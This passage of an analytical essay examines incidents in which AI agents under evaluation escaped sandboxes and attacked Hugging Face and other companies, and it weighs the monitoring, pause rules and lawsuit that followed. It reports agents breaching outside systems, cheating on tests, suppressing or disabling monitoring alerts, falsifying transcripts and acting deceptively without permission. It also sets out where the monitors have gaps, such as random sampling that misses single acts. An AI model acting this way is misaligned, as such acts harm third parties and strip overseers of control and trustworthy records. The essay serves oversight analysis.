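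The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's own security monitor did not raise an alert until 19 July, when it detected unusual activity in OpenAI's systems. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation, found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the evaluation to the breach on 20 July.

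OpenAI had monitors for misaligned behaviour but wasn't running them in this evaluation, as the company acknowledged in a post summarised in Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. According to thezvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the journalist Harry Booth reported that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. The default matters because it applies when nobody considers whether to monitor. If monitoring is on by default, anyone who wants it off has to ask for an exception and can be made to justify it.

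Outside testers had also seen the hazard. thezvi, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, relays AISI's findings that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% of the time. Two earlier OpenAI models cheated most often by attacking a system other than the target. Sol had noticed the limit it was breaking in at least half of its attempts. An instruction is therefore a weak safeguard even if the model understands it, and planners shouldn't treat it like a barrier that works whether or not the model cooperates.

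### Anthropic's open sandbox

Anthropic found its incidents because the news from OpenAI prompted it to look. thezvi explains in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that a miscommunication had left the sandbox for some cybersecurity evaluations with full internet access, so Anthropic's models didn't need to break out. In three cases a model got into a real company's systems, at first treating them as part of the test. One model detected the mistake and stopped. The attack continued in the other two cases, and in one of them outsiders downloaded a malicious package 15 times.

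By thezvi's count, the sandbox was open 141,006 times. Even if the true number is much smaller, almost every run ended without a breach, so the staff saw no sign that their isolation had failed. Long experience would not have helped them, because they were getting the kind of misleading feedback that Kahneman and Klein describe.

More judgement at the planning stage would probably have made little difference either, because the people involved already believed the sandbox was isolated. The isolation test in the one-page plan would have revealed the open connection within minutes, and a written rule is a good way to make sure someone runs the test. thezvi criticises both companies for not first having their models try to break out, a more demanding version of the same test.

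### The September training run

By September OpenAI had banned internet access during high-risk work, widened its monitoring and adopted the 30-minute rule for urgent alerts. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Business Today, the company's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

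In July, by comparison, OpenAI discovered what the agents had done 12 days after they returned to the internet. Most of the improvement must come from having monitors switched on at all. Internet access is also one of the easier things to detect, because training runs aren't supposed to have any.

Although the company had identified the hazard and written the 30-minute rule, the response was slower than the detection. NDTV reported that staff shut down the run about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, and California's lawsuit alleges a two-hour delay. If the alert counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, as internet access presumably does, the rule required staff to pause the run about two hours earlier than NDTV says they shut it down.

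OpenAI's remedy was to automate the first decision. Under the measures it described in November, work stops if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This is a sensible use of a fixed rule, since a false alarm wastes little more than computing time.

OpenAI's voluntary 11-day halt afterwards still depended on judgement, because the alert concerned one run and somebody had to decide that the same weakness might affect other runs.

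### Replaying July with the new monitors

OpenAI tested its newer monitoring by replaying the recorded July activity through it. By the company's account, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that OpenAI has published no independent validation.

How good these figures look depends on where the replay starts. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face. An alert "more than 30 hours" ahead therefore probably counts from 9 July, when agents broke out of the sandbox itself.

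The developers also knew what they were looking for. After the incident, OpenAI improved its ability to find these types of behaviour in old records, so a replay of the same records is a fairly easy test. The 15-minute response in September is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what that model would do.

OpenAI recognises that its first layer of detectors may miss unfamiliar misconduct. It sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the next layer anyway. Suppose a new kind of misconduct never triggers the detectors, and happens on 14 separate occasions. The chance that the next layer sees at least one of them is:

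1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%

Random checks are therefore a reasonable way to discover a habit, but a single disastrous act would escape the second layer 95% of the time.

An earlier replay, on different records from OpenAI's internal use of a long-running model, caught considerably more misconduct than the old safeguards had. OpenAI judged everything the replay missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, a model searched other machines after a resource disappeared, and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. Another reviewer could reasonably have rated that case as more severe, because the July attack also grew out of agents looking for ways around a missing resource.

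Even with a perfect alert, OpenAI would still have had to decide what to do. The responders of 27 June had an alert two weeks ahead instead of 30 hours, and they let the evaluation continue. The replay supports the claim that OpenAI would have known sooner, but whether it would have stopped the agents depends on the rules about pausing and whether people follow them.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

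OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was deceptive and took unauthorised actions in tests. This is the only case here in which a company acted before any known harm to outsiders. In November OpenAI cited it as an example of holding back a model when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

This result is encouraging for a process that combines tests with judgement, especially since the company gave up a product its competitors would have had to respond to. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed a pass mark for deception or for acting without permission, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the model failed a written standard or senior staff became uneasy about the results. The difference will matter when the next model does slightly better and the same people have to decide again.

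The decision also came late in development, after training and internal tests in which the model had the chance to cause the kind of trouble seen in July. A good decision about release is weak evidence of how well anyone analysed the hazards of the training run.

### California's lawsuit

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's main business, on 16 November 2026. As part of its unfair-competition claim, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that no court has ruled on any of these allegations.

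The complaint also says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents when the state sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI itself reported the events in the larger figure, and they were not necessarily successful attacks. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *What Also Happened*, OpenAI says it is notifying affected third parties on a rolling basis and has already notified dozens.

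OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out, and points to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic's incidents support this objection, but they aren't evidence against the more specific allegation that OpenAI ignored warnings about its own agents.

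OpenAI's report helps the state's case on that allegation because it dates the warnings and records the advice not to stop. OpenAI's best defence may be that staff foresaw agents misusing a shared service but not hundreds of them organising an attack on another company. Even one of the METR report's specialist investigators was surprised, calling it "an absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But the smaller hazard was already enough reason to stop, because a planner doesn't need to predict which of the many possible harms to outsiders will follow when agents have forbidden internet access.

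The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against both companies, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is trivial for OpenAI, although a court could count violations quite differently. More importantly, the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

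The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint also cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is a problem for the newer safeguards, and it makes the one-page plan's limit of ten minutes without a working monitor as important as its rule about urgent alerts.

### How far to trust these cases

Most of the evidence comes from the companies whose planning is in question. METR's investigation is the main outside check, but OpenAI set its scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues put the official start at 26 June, though almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the training incidents in May, OpenAI's response or its planned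 remedies. The researchers had six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated.

Their report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did and why, but it can't show whether OpenAI's staff planned the evaluation badly. METR has called for investigations that also look for root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

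Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. A reader who knows about the attack can pick out the alert of 27 June at once, but the person on call may have seen dozens of others that week. OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts its staff reviewed that summer or how often they were right to let a run continue. One wrong decision in 500 would be a weaker case for replacing their judgement with a rule than one in five.

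As with the Department of Energy's event reports, nobody outside the companies can compare the failures with the runs that went well. AISI's cheating rates are a partial exception because they are shares of all attempts, but they come from tests rather than ordinary training.

The cases also come only from companies that looked for incidents and published what they found. Anthropic had not noticed its models breaching real companies, and it might still not know if OpenAI had not disclosed what happened in July. A developer that reports no incidents may have better isolation than either company, or it may never have checked its old transcripts.
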